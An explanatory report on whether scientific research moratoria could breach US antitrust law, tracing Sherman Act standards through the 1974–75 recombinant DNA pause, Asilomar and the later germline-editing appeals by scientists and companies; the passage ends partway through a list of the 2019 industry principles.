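# Antitrust Status of Research Moratoria Agreed by Scientists and Nonprofit Institutions

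## The questions antitrust law asks of a research moratorium

A research moratorium is a collective decision or appeal to stop a specified kind of research for a time. In the best-known case, in 1974–75, molecular biologists held off from certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. Since 2015, scientists have made similar appeals over heritable genome editing, meaning changes to human DNA that later generations would inherit. These moratoria grew out of debates about safety and ethics. Antitrust law, which protects competition, hardly figured in those debates, and no antitrust challenge to any of these moratoria has come to light.

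That is a little surprising, because rivals who agree to stop supplying something usually face serious antitrust trouble. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tells businesses that an agreement to restrict production, sales or output is just as illegal as an agreement on price, since reducing supply raises prices. It once challenged oil importers who jointly refused to import or sell lubricants in Puerto Rico because they wanted the legislature to repeal an environmental fee. The FTC alleged that their agreement was inherently likely to harm competition. Scientists who agree not to run an experiment also withhold something together, often with the government's next step in mind. How similar the two kinds of agreement are in law depends on one short statute and more than a century of court decisions about it.

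### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the U.S. *Sherman Act* of 1890 outlaws "every contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade or commerce among the states or with foreign nations. A violation is a felony, with a maximum fine of $100 million for a corporation and $1 million for anyone else, and up to ten years in prison for individuals. In practice, prosecutors reserve criminal charges for clear-cut cartels, so the organizers of a research pause would have more reason to worry about a civil suit. The act's definition of a "person" includes corporations and associations, with no exception for universities, charities or learned societies.

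A plaintiff has to establish three elements: an agreement, an unreasonable restraint, and an effect on trade or commerce.

An agreement is a common commitment between separate parties. It needs no signature, and a court can infer it from conduct. *Sherman Act Section 1 Fundamentals*, a practice note from the law firm King & Spalding, explains that Section 1 does not cover decisions a firm makes alone. The FTC illustrates the difference with gas stations. If every station in an area raises its price by the same amount at the same time, the owners may all be reacting to a rise in the wholesale price, which is lawful. If they talked to each other and agreed on a common plan, it may be a violation. A laboratory that shelves an experiment because its own staff think it too dangerous is also acting alone. An open letter that asks every laboratory to stop is harder to classify. The FTC warns that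 public invitations to coordinate can also raise concerns, as when a company announces that it will end a price war if its rival does the same.

Courts read the word "unreasonable" into Section 1 because the literal text would cover almost all business activity. In the FTC's example, two people who form a partnership restrain trade in some sense because they stop competing with each other. The Supreme Court settled the point in the Standard Oil case of 1911. In a 1972 passage quoted in *Restraints of Trade*, it acknowledged that a narrow enough reading could turn any commercial contract into a violation. Its 2018 decision in *Ohio et al. v. American Express Co. et al* restates the rule that "restraint of trade" means undue restraint, and that Section 1 outlaws only unreasonable restraints.

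The *Sherman Act* applies only to trade or commerce. Zimbroff, Suryanarayan and Scott (2015) recall in *Antitrust Issues Affecting Colleges and Universities* that Senator John Sherman scoffed at the idea of applying his act to schools, but courts have since done so. According to the US government's note to the OECD, *Publicly funded education markets* (2019), enforcers consider whether the conduct is commercial, not whether the institution is. A federal appeals court used the same reasoning in *United States v. Brown University* (1993) to hold that nonprofit universities engage in commerce when they exchange education for tuition. Scientific moratoria tend to have signatories in several countries, and the act reaches conduct in foreign commerce, other than imports, only if it has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on commerce within the United States, on imports, or on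 the business of American exporters.

### The three standards of review

Courts have three ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable, and the choice among them often decides the case.

Under the per se rule, a court condemns the agreement without hearing its justification. Gas station owners who agree on a price per gallon cannot defend themselves by showing that the price was fair or that it saved them from cut-throat competition. The US note to the OECD lists output restrictions among the per se offenses, next to price fixing and the division of markets, which makes the rule a threat to any agreement to stop. In 2021, however, the Supreme Court explained in *National Collegiate Athletic Assn. v. Alston* that judges should not summarily condemn a restraint until they have "considerable experience with the type of restraint at issue" and can predict that it would fail in nearly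 every instance. No known decision concerns a scientific moratorium, so its defenders could argue that courts lack that experience. A plaintiff would reply that a moratorium is an output restriction, and that courts have plenty of experience with those.

The quick look is a shortened inquiry in which the court presumes harm and immediately asks the defendant to justify the restraint. One example involves an agreement that one of the parties called a moratorium. In 1998 the record companies PolyGram and Warner were about to release a joint album by the Three Tenors, the opera singers José Carreras, Plácido Domingo and Luciano Pavarotti. Each company also sold an older Three Tenors album, and PolyGram worried that promotion of the old albums would hurt the new one. The companies agreed to stop advertising and discounting the old albums from August 1 to October 15. Both then denied the agreement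 in writing, while their executives privately assured one another that they would keep to it. The FTC found that the agreement was illegal.

PolyGram appealed and lost. In *PolyGram Holding, Inc., et al. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2005), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. presumed the arrangement unlawful, rather than treating it as illegal per se, because a pause in discounts and advertising looked so much like price fixing. PolyGram then had to explain why consumers would not suffer or what competitive benefit made up for the harm. It argued that the pause kept each company from free-riding on the joint promotion of the new album. The court held that this did not rebut the presumption, and that the arrangement was unlawful even though the pause lasted only about ten weeks.

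The *PolyGram* judges also explained that such a presumption arises when a practice bears a "close family resemblance" to one that courts have already condemned. They saw the three standards as points on a continuum, with the depth of the inquiry fitted to the case. The legal treatment of a research moratorium therefore depends largely on which practices it resembles. An agreement among competing firms to delay a product looks like a cartel's cut in output. A scientific society's rule against a hazardous experiment looks more like a code of ethics, and the FTC accepts that professional associations may adopt reasonable codes to protect the public. But the FTC objects to codes that unreasonably limit how members compete, and it challenged an organization of store planners that tried to stop its members from offering free or discounted designs.

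Courts can also approve an agreement after a quick look. In *Alston*, the Supreme Court cited a case about a group of moving companies with roughly 6 percent of their market. If they had cut back, the firms with the other 94 percent would have taken over the business. A pause that only a few small laboratories joined might be lawful for the same reason. But organizers generally want everyone to join, so this defense gets weaker as the pause becomes more effective.

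Most restraints go to the rule of reason, the full inquiry. The everyday example here is the credit card. American Express had contracts that barred shops from nudging customers at the till toward cards with lower merchant fees, and the federal government and several states sued. The U.S. Supreme Court used a framework that shifts the burden of proof back and forth:

1. The plaintiff must prove that the restraint has a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market. Direct proof would be lower output, higher prices or worse quality. Indirect proof would be market power together with some evidence that the restraint harms competition.
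2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendant must show a procompetitive rationale, meaning some way in which the restraint helps competition.
3. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that less anticompetitive means could reasonably achieve the same benefits.

The governments suing American Express lost at the first step. They had shown that merchants paid higher fees, but a card network also serves cardholders, and the Court required proof of harm across both groups. A group of professors counted 897 rule-of-reason decisions since 1977 and found that 809 of them, or 90 percent, ended at this step because the plaintiff had not shown a substantial anticompetitive effect; the Court cited the count in *Alston*. The step would probably be harder still in a challenge to a pause in early research, where there may be no product yet and so no price or output to measure.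 It is somewhat easier when the defendants are competitors. The Court noted in *American Express* that it had found agreements between competitors anticompetitive without defining the market precisely.

The college athletes in *Alston* won under the full rule of reason. They challenged limits that the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs college sports, had placed on benefits such as graduate scholarships and paid tutoring. The NCAA did not dispute its power over the market for athletes' labor. It could not tie most of its rules to what sports fans want, and the trial court found that substantially less restrictive rules would protect any remaining benefit. The Supreme Court agreed, though it added that defendants need not use the least restrictive means. It also refused to relax the law for restraints that serve social aims other than competition, which makes a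 moratorium harder to defend on safety grounds.

### Who can enforce the law

The Justice Department can ask a federal court to stop a violation of Section 1, and it alone can bring federal criminal charges. The FTC works mainly through Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition". In a case like *PolyGram*, the analysis is the same as under Section 1. The FTC's power over nonprofit bodies has limits, but where it has jurisdiction, it can hold a trial before its own administrative law judge and issue a cease-and-desist order, which the losing party can appeal to the federal courts.

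State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or on behalf of the state itself as a purchaser. They can also sue under state law, since every state has its own competition statute, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

Private parties bring most antitrust suits, according to the FTC. They can seek an injunction or treble damages (three times their proven losses), and may recover attorneys' fees if they win. They cannot sue under the FTC Act. A company that had hoped to sell the forbidden technique, or a supplier that lost orders, might sue over a research moratorium.

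### Why the absence of a lawsuit settles little

Courts rule only on cases that someone brings. If no enforcer sued over a pause, the pause may have been lawful, but it may equally be that nobody lost enough money or that nobody thought of suing. FTC investigations are generally not public, so an agency might even have investigated the pause and dropped the matter without outsiders knowing.

The drug industry shows the risk of assuming that antitrust law permits conduct it doesn't address. Companies and health agencies increasingly act as if joint research done before any product is in sight, which they call "pre-competitive," had a safe harbor from antitrust law. In *Pre-Competition*, Contreras and Vertinsky (2016) could find no statute, regulation, agency guidance, consent decree or judicial decision that recognizes one. The Justice Department and the FTC have said that rivals can harm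 competition in research before a product exists, and the FTC lists R&D plans among the topics that are risky for competitors to discuss. Congress has softened the remedies for joint research if the participants give public notice of it, but it is hard to see how that helps people who agree to do no research.

Making an agreement public counts somewhat in its favor. The American Antitrust Institute argues in *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026) that no well-advised wrongdoer would choose a public, written agreement when a secret one would do. That reasoning helps scientists who publish their appeal in a journal. But the Institute also warns that some open collaborations are a cover for price fixing, and the NCAA lost in court over rules it had adopted publicly. There is currently little official guidance. The agencies' 2000 guidelines contained a safe harbor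 for collaborations with no more than 20 percent of the affected market, though it did not cover agreements that were illegal per se. The safe harbor is no longer in force, and the International Center for Law & Economics has asked the agencies to restore it.

### The order of questions

No ruling on a research moratorium exists, so the practical approach is to test each pause against the elements of an antitrust claim one at a time. Six questions cover these elements.

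1. *What did the pause stop, and who took part?* A halt to one class of experiment in university laboratories is a different thing from a halt to a product that competing companies were about to sell.
2. *Was there an agreement?* Without one there is no case under Section 1, however complete the halt.
3. *Is the conduct protected as speech, petitioning or labor action?* Petitioning protection, which lawyers call the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, shields joint efforts to persuade government. The labor exemption lets employees act together over their work.
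4. *Does the agreement restrain trade or commerce?* The answer depends on the transactions that the pause affects, so nonprofit status does not settle it.
5. *Can the participants justify it?* Here the standard of review matters most, because under the per se rule a court would never hear the justification.
6. *Who could sue?* A private plaintiff must show antitrust injury, a loss that comes from reduced competition, and being worse off because of the pause is not enough.

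## The recombinant DNA pause of 1974–75

In July 1974, eleven scientists published a letter calling for a halt to recombinant DNA experiments. A meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, ended the halt and replaced it with graded safety rules. Accounts often say, incorrectly, that scientists agreed to the halt at Asilomar.

Even a careful article by the historian Yi (2025), *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, mistakenly says in its introduction that the Asilomar participants called for the pause, although it later gives the right order. Berg, Baltimore, Brenner and colleagues (1975), who organized the conference, wrote in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that the participants were particularly concerned with whether the pause called for in July 1974 should end. The order matters legally because the July 1974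 letter is the possible agreement under Section 1, while the rules that came out of Asilomar had a federal agency's backing within a day.

### From one laboratory's decision to a public letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, to bacterial DNA. His student Janet Mertz hoped to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. After she described the plan at a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the *E. coli* step.

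Berg's laboratory made that decision on its own, so it raises no issue under Section 1. But his group lost its lead as a result. Yi argues that the decision gave an opportunity to the Stanford geneticist Stanley Cohen and to Herbert Boyer, a biochemist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). They worked with plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to one another. In 1973 they joined DNA from two plasmids and got *E. coli* to copy the combined DNA.

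Boyer described the work that June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal research meeting. Two of his listeners asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to schedule a discussion of the hazards. The participants still there on the last morning voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, a private nonprofit body that advises the US government, and to make the letter public. The Singer-Söll letter appeared in the journal *Science* on September 21, 1973. It warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and it asked the Academy to set up a study committee but did not ask anyone to stop work.

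The Academy put Berg in charge, and on April 17, 1974, he met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reconstructs what followed. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds most such research, from 1975 to 1981. Cohen came to MIT the day after the meeting and learned that no plasmid expert had attended. He feared that the committee would single out his field, and threatened to write a separate letter. Berg invited him to sign the committee's letter instead, and later added three more scientists, including Boyer. So at least one signer seems to have joined partly to protect his own line of research.

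The Academy's president, Philip Handler, did not want the document to look like a private letter from scientists to their colleagues, so the group became an official Academy committee shortly before publication. Academy reviewers also helped turn a draft that presented the pause as the signers' own sacrifice into a call for all scientists to join it. The Academy may therefore count as a party to the pause, along with the eleven signers.

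### What the letter asked scientists to stop

The Academy released the letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, at a press conference on July 18, 1974, and *Science* printed it on July 26. In it, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to join them in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment.

- **Type 1** was the construction of new, self-copying bacterial plasmids that might bring antibiotic resistance, or the ability to form bacterial toxins, into strains that lacked them. It also covered new plasmids that combined resistance to several clinically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with the same combination already existed in nature.
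- **Type 2** was the linking of DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to self-copying DNA, such as bacterial plasmids or the DNA of other viruses.

All other recombinant DNA work could continue. The signers asked scientists only to weigh carefully any plans for a third kind of experiment, which joined animal DNA to the DNA of plasmids or of viruses that infect bacteria.

In May 1974 the *New York Times* reported that John Morrow, a student of Berg's, had worked with Cohen and Boyer to put frog DNA into bacteria. The article described the prospect of bacteria that would produce insulin for diabetics. Most such experiments fell under the request for care, so the pause, as worded, left open the work with the clearest commercial prospects.

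The letter set no end date for the deferral, which was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The signers conceded that they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risk, and that some worthwhile experiments would be postponed or perhaps abandoned. They also asked the director of NIH to consider setting up an advisory committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting early in 1975.

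A plaintiff's lawyer would probably cite the last sentence first, with its appeal to all scientists in the field "to join us in agreeing not to initiate" the two types of experiment. A published appeal in those words may or may not create an agreement in law.

All eleven signers worked at universities or nonprofit research institutions, and none signed on behalf of a company. Berg, Cohen, Ronald Davis and David Hogness were at Stanford, and Boyer was at UCSF. The others were David Baltimore of MIT, Daniel Nathans of Johns Hopkins, Richard Roblin of Harvard Medical School, James Watson of Harvard and the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, Sherman Weissman of Yale, and Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University.

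### Who complied

By most accounts, all scientists complied with the 1974–75 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as universally observed, despite protests from many scientists. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, also found that adherence was universal.

The claim that scientists complied is hard to verify. The letter provided for no inspections, reports or penalties, so the claim presumably rests on the absence of any known breach. Some direct evidence of compliance comes from Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, who sent the signers a 16-page memorandum in August 1974 and distributed hundreds of copies to other molecular biologists. He pledged to stop the Type 1 experiments he was already doing and not to begin any of Type 2. This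 went further than the letter's closing sentence, which covered only new experiments. An antitrust lawyer would also see the memorandum as a written acceptance of the signers' invitation, though Curtiss did not endorse the invitation's whole scope.

Governments abroad soon got involved. According to Fredrickson, the French research funding agency imposed a similar moratorium through its grant reviews in the summer of 1974. In Britain, the Medical Research Council set up a working party to decide on a response for British science. A French laboratory that held off on the experiments may therefore have been complying with its funder as much as with the letter.

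Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, wished that the Academy had presented its statement "less pompously". *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson 2010) notes that the journal *Nature* had printed the letter with omissions. Anderson was particularly aggrieved because a missing word made it look as if the signers wanted to ban his long-running research.

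### The patent application filed during the pause

While the committee was drafting its letter, Stanford was considering a patent. Niels Reimers, the university's head of technology licensing, read the *New York Times* report on the frog experiment and contacted Cohen. Cohen hesitated, but Reimers persuaded him that universities should not leave the profits from such research to industry. Cohen submitted an invention disclosure on June 24, 1974, less than four weeks before the letter came out with his name on it. On November 4, in the middle of the pause, Stanford filed a patent application naming Cohen and Boyer as the inventors.

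There is an ordinary explanation for why Stanford applied for the patent during the pause, though the timing looks bad. US law gave inventors one year from publication to apply, as NIH's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977) explains, and Cohen and Boyer first published their method in November 1973. If Stanford had waited for the pause to end, it would have lost the patent.

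Some colleagues still objected. Stanford's attorney asked Morrow and Robert Helling, each a co-author of one of the papers, to sign waivers saying that they were not inventors, and both refused. Morrow wrote in January 1975 that the patent must not restrain other scientists' research. In February, Reimers reported to a Stanford administrator on a discussion with the university's biochemists about how it looked to seek a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow". They considered abandoning the application or handing it to an outside body. Berg worried that publicity about the patent would derail the safety talks, and most of the field did not learn of it before Asilomar.

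A plaintiff could use these facts to argue that two scientists with a stake in a new technique restrained trade by asking everyone else to hold back from using it, but this argument has weaknesses. The pause applied to Cohen and Boyer too, and Type 1 covered much of Cohen's own field. A lasting halt would also have made the patent less valuable, because a patent earns royalties when other people use the invention. Stanford's lawyers said that neither man would personally profit from the patent.

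The commercial money came after the pause. In June 1975, the Asilomar organizers wrote that the new techniques still had no practical application. Boyer founded the biotechnology company Genentech with the venture capitalist Robert Swanson in April 1976, more than a year after the pause. Cohen did not join Genentech but became an adviser to Cetus, another young biotechnology firm. Licensing of the Cohen-Boyer patents eventually brought in about $255 million. Public and charitable money had paid for the underlying research. NIH was one supporter, and *Letter from Niels Reimers to Recombinant DNA Process File S74 43* (Reimers, 1976) lists the American Cancer Society as another.

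### How Asilomar ended the pause

About 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar from February 24 to 27, 1975. Berg chose the final list of participants, and NIH paid most of the cost.

Fredrickson lists a few participants who worked for companies or company research institutes: the Merck Institute, General Electric, the Roche Institute of Molecular Biology, the British research division of the drug maker Searle, and the Italian company Lepetit. No one formally represented an organization, but employees of possible commercial rivals were discussing which research should go ahead and under what conditions. The FTC warns competitors about this sort of discussion.

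The participants replaced the halt with containment, meaning precautions to keep organisms from escaping. Physical containment relied on specially equipped laboratories, and biological containment on bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside them. Working groups sorted experiments by estimated hazard and assigned stricter precautions to the more dangerous ones. Participants argued about the categories until the last hour, partly because a high rating could force a researcher to use one of the few high-containment facilities.

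On the final morning Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, asked for a show of hands on a statement that work should proceed with appropriate safeguards and that "the pause is over". Berg recorded an overwhelming consensus. The participants also agreed, with reservations, that some experiments should still not go ahead. Four or five people voted against the organizers' provisional statement as a whole, including Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the letter of July 1974. Watson had called for the moratorium to end without the kind of restrictions one working group proposed, and Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording.

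Science for the People, an activist group that included several molecular biologists, asked the conference to continue the moratorium until the public had more say. The conference did not formally discuss the request.

On February 28, the day after the meeting closed, a new NIH advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The purely private pause had therefore lasted a little over seven months. Some restrictions continued much longer, but in the United States they now came from a federal agency that could attach conditions to its grants.

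### The NIH guidelines and private companies

NIH issued full guidelines on June 23, 1976. They took effect that day for its own laboratories and for its grantees and contractors. NIH (1976) announced that it expected other laboratories to adopt them too, but it had no power to make private companies do so. The US Commerce Department stated in *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* that the guidelines had no legal effect on private research and bound only those the government paid to do the work.

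Even so, companies came to follow the guidelines. Grace reports that laboratories outside NIH's reach did so voluntarily, but companies also had reason to expect a law if they did not. In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies recommended legislation to cover all recombinant DNA work, public and private. Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Paul Rogers introduced a bill for the administration, but Congress did not pass it that session.

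Patents offered another route to compliance. In June 1976 Stanford asked NIH how it should handle patents on recombinant DNA. At a scientific meeting that month, Cohen said the university intended to require companies to follow the guidelines as a condition of their licenses. NIH then sought comments from many firms, including Eli Lilly, Merck, Pfizer, DuPont and Cetus. NIH found that the industry commentators had reservations about mandatory compliance, but that most would accept it as a term in a patent license. Several thought this could only be a stopgap until legislation or regulation arrived.

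In March 1978, NIH decided to let universities keep their rights to recombinant DNA inventions made with federal support. Its director, Fredrickson (1978), told a Senate subcommittee in his *Statement on Patent Policy* that the universities' patent agreements would have to ensure that licensees met the NIH containment standards. A company that accepted this term was making a commitment to the patent holder under a federal policy, rather than agreeing with its rivals to hold back.

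The guidelines did affect competition. In the race to clone the insulin gene, work with human DNA required a P4 laboratory, the highest level of containment. Genentech avoided this requirement by paying chemists to build an artificial gene, since the rules targeted the unknown fragments that might come with natural DNA. A rival group at UCSF, which had NIH funding, broke the rules in 1977 by using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, and later destroyed the resulting clones. Walter Gilbert of Harvard had to take his team's work to a P4 laboratory in Britain. Genentech announced bacterial production of human insulin in 1978, and Yi argues that the race might have ended differently without Asilomar.

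This is the best evidence that research safety rules could change who won a commercial market. But it concerns the NIH guidelines, and no comparable evidence is known from the seven months of the private pause.

### No known antitrust objection at the time

No official, company or scientist is known to have raised antitrust law as an objection to the pause, although there were several occasions to do so.

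At Asilomar, a panel of lawyers spent an evening on the scientists' legal exposure. In Fredrickson's account, they covered negligence, strict liability, workers' compensation and the possible role of workplace safety regulators. Harold Green, a Washington lawyer who spoke earlier in the meeting, praised the moratorium as a model for how science should deal with such issues. Nothing in the account suggests that any of the lawyers warned about antitrust.

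Industry lawyers had a chance to raise the antitrust question in April 1977. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) lists witnesses from Eli Lilly and the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, each accompanied by a general counsel. By then the pause had been over for two years, and the question facing industry was whether Congress would regulate private research.

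In June 1978, the Senate Subcommittee on Monopoly and Anticompetitive Activities called Fredrickson to testify. His prepared statement deals with who should own and license recombinant DNA patents, and it does not mention the moratorium. This omission is the most telling one, because the subcommittee's subject was anticompetitive activity. The statement does report the Justice Department's view that the government should own inventions from research it had sponsored. The department's representative on the interagency committee came from its Land and Natural Resources Division, not its Antitrust Division.

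Antitrust became a topic in biotechnology policy a few years later, once an industry had developed. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment's *Commercial Biotechnology* (1984) included a chapter on how antitrust law affected research, joint ventures and licensing.

### Fact sheet

| Question | The recombinant DNA pause |
|---|---|
| Parties | Eleven scientists at universities and nonprofit research institutions signed the letter as members of a National Academy of Sciences committee. They addressed it to scientists worldwide. |
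| Conduct stopped | Type 1: certain new plasmids carrying antibiotic resistance or toxin genes. Type 2: joining animal virus DNA to self-copying DNA. Putting other animal DNA into bacteria called for care but not deferral. |
| Duration | July 18, 1974, to February 27, 1975. NIH interim rules followed on February 28, and full guidelines on June 23, 1976. |
| Enforcement | The letter had no monitoring or penalties. France applied a similar halt through its grant reviews. From February 1975, NIH rules covered federally supported laboratories in the United States. |
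| Money at stake | The techniques had no practical application yet. Stanford applied for the Cohen-Boyer patent during the pause, and licensing later earned about $255 million. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976. |

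## Later pauses: germline editing, bird flu and mirror life

Germline editing is a harder case under antitrust law than recombinant DNA because companies were involved. All eleven signers of the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA worked at universities or nonprofit institutes. In 2015, a company's chief executive was among the first to call for a halt to germline editing, and in 2019 competing companies signed a joint statement on the subject.

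Germline editing, the usual name for heritable genome editing, alters sperm, eggs or embryos. Somatic editing alters other cells, such as a patient's blood cells, and the patient's children don't inherit the changes. CRISPR-Cas9, a cheap and fairly simple tool for altering DNA at a chosen spot, made the debate urgent. The companies that spoke against germline editing were mostly developing somatic treatments.

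### The calls of March 2015

On March 12, 2015, Edward Lanphier and four co-authors published a comment in *Nature* that asked scientists to agree not to modify human embryos, even for research. Lanphier was chief executive of Sangamo BioSciences, a California company working on gene-editing treatments, and chairman of the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine (ARM), a trade body for cell and gene therapy. Another author, Fyodor Urnov, was a scientist at Sangamo. According to Scientific American's *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists*, the authors feared that a public outcry "could hinder a promising area of therapeutic development". Because Sangamo worked in that area, part of their public case for a halt was commercial.

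On June 2, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine (2015), which then had more than 220 members, called for a voluntary moratorium and described the *Nature* comment as its own. A plaintiff could therefore present the comment as the position of a trade body whose members included competing companies, and not just as the opinion of five people. The comment was also broader than most later appeals, because it covered laboratory work that would never lead to a pregnancy. Some scientists were planning such work, including Xingxu Huang, a geneticist at ShanghaiTech University, who was asking his ethics committee for permission to edit discarded human embryos.

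A week after the *Nature* comment, *Science* published a milder appeal online, which came out of a meeting in Napa, California, that January. *A Prudent Path Forward* (Baltimore, Berg, Botchan and colleagues, 2015) recommended steps to "strongly discourage" any attempt at germline modification for clinical use, even in countries whose laws might allow it. It encouraged laboratory research on the technique and did not use the word "moratorium". Two of its 18 authors, David Baltimore and Paul Berg, had signed the 1974 letter. Unlike that letter, the 2015 paper did not ask other scientists to join an agreement and contained no promise about its authors' own work.

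Several of them disclosed financial interests at the end of the article. Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing, and Martin Jinek had co-founded Caribou Biosciences. Doudna and the Harvard geneticist George Church had co-founded Editas Medicine. Edward Penhoet was a director of Alta Partners, an investment firm that held shares in Kite Pharmaceuticals, and three authors were inventors on patents filed by their institutions. The philosopher Christian (2022), in *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy*, argues that ties like these give the public reason to be cautious when leading scientists draft moratoria, but says he does not accuse them of corruption. The ties would help an antitrust plaintiff show motive, but a shared motive would not by itself establish an agreement.

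### Two companies and a summit

Some new CRISPR companies soon made their own promises. In August 2015, Intellia Therapeutics' *Intellia Statement on Germline Editing* (2015) cited the White House view that editing the germline for clinical purposes was a line that should not be crossed for now. Intellia said it had not pursued germline editing and would not do so unless scientists and society came to agree on it.

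On December 1, Intellia Therapeutics and its competitor CRISPR Therapeutics issued a joint statement that germline editing was outside the scope of their research and development. They committed to "refraining from directly modifying germline cells" and not to develop any clinical use of germline editing. The Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group that opposes such uses, welcomed the statement and quotes its main passage in *The Third Rail of the CRISPR Moonshot*.

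Intellia's August statement was one company's decision, which Section 1 does not cover. In December, two rivals made the same commitment in one document, which looks like an agreement. The August statement would still help the defense, since it suggests Intellia would have stayed out of germline editing anyway. The commitment also did not cover the whole industry. According to the Center, Editas had still not made its position clear in early 2016.

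The joint statement came out on the first day of an international summit in Washington, hosted by the US, British and Chinese academies. The organizing committee published its conclusions on December 3, according to the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015). The full text, later printed in *Issues in Science and Technology*, lists 12 committee members, including Baltimore, Berg and Doudna. The committee wrote that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with clinical use until researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was broad societal consensus about the proposed application. Laboratory research on embryos could continue, as long as nobody used the edited cells to start a pregnancy. The committee spoke only for itself, as *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* points out, so attendees did not commit to anything.

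Later that month, Congress added a clause to the federal budget that stopped the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any clinical trial involving edited embryos. Congress has since renewed it. Because such a trial needs the FDA's approval, the Los Angeles Times (2019) called the clause a legal barrier to germline editing in the United States. The clause did not cover privately funded laboratory work that did not involve a pregnancy. All the calls and company statements of 2015 came before the clause took effect. By the time of the calls from 2019 onward, Americans could not lawfully pursue the clinical use they were being asked to refrain from.

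### The 2019 call for a moratorium

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child followed. He had not complied with the scientists' appeals, which contained no penalty for people who ignored them. He had founded two biotechnology companies, and Christian counts financial incentives, ambition and sympathy for patients among his likely motives. Cohen (2019) reported in *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* that at least six scientists knew of his plans or of the pregnancies but kept quiet at his request. A court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice.

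On March 13, 2019, 18 scientists and bioethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on the clinical use of germline editing. The lead author was Eric Lander, the head of the Broad Institute, a nonprofit research center in Massachusetts. Berg signed again. Other signers included Feng Zhang, a co-founder of Editas, and Emmanuelle Charpentier, a co-founder of CRISPR Therapeutics. The group suggested a fixed period and thought five years might be appropriate. The proposed moratorium did not cover laboratory research or somatic treatments.

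Lander and his co-authors asked each government to pledge not to allow clinical germline editing during the moratorium. Afterwards, a country that wanted to permit a particular use would give public notice, take part in an international assessment and make sure that its people broadly supported the decision. When Cohen asked how anyone could enforce such a pledge, Lander replied that countries could use "international opprobrium". NIH director Francis Collins backed the call and told the *Los Angeles Times* that this was the US government's position.

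Other leaders of the field did not sign. Doudna turned down Zhang's request to do so, saying that the proposal mostly repeated earlier discussions. Baltimore agreed that germline editing was not yet safe, but saw no need for a moratorium and had previously called such a ban "draconian". Helen O'Neill, a molecular geneticist at University College London, worried that a moratorium could cause important research to lose funding. Such disagreement would make it hard for a plaintiff to argue that the whole field had made a common commitment.

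Business leaders also appealed to the government a month later. Sixty-two people signed a letter to the US health secretary, Alex Azar, dated April 24 and published by the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy (ASGCT, 2019). They asked the government to work toward a "binding global moratorium" on clinical germline editing. Sixteen of the signers worked for biotechnology companies, including five from Editas, three from Cellectis and two each from Beam Therapeutics and Homology Medicines. Seven were chief executives. The signers sent copies to the heads of two agencies and to leading members of Congress. They made no promise to each other about what their own companies would do.

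### What thirteen companies signed in August 2019

On August 27, 2019, 13 companies signed a statement of principles that came closer to such a promise (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, 2019). They included Editas, Intellia and CRISPR Therapeutics, the three leading CRISPR companies of 2015, as well as Sangamo, which Lanphier had led, and Caribou, which Doudna had co-founded. The other eight were Tmunity, Precision Biosciences, LogicBio, Homology Medicines, Casebia, BlueRock, bluebird bio and Audentes. ARM's website now gives the number of signatories as 15 without listing them, so two more presumably joined later.

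The full text appears in the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *ARM Gene Editing Task Force Therapeutic Developers' Statement of Principles* (2019). It has five principles:

1. The companies endorse somatic editing, and consider that it "should remain" the main objective of companies developing treatments.
2. They support technical standards, for instance on how to measure unintended edits.
3. They want existing regulators, such as the FDA, to stay in charge, and warn that additional oversight bodies could delay research.
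4. They consider germline editing inappropriate in human clinical settings for now, and state that they are not modifying germline cells for use in clinical studies.
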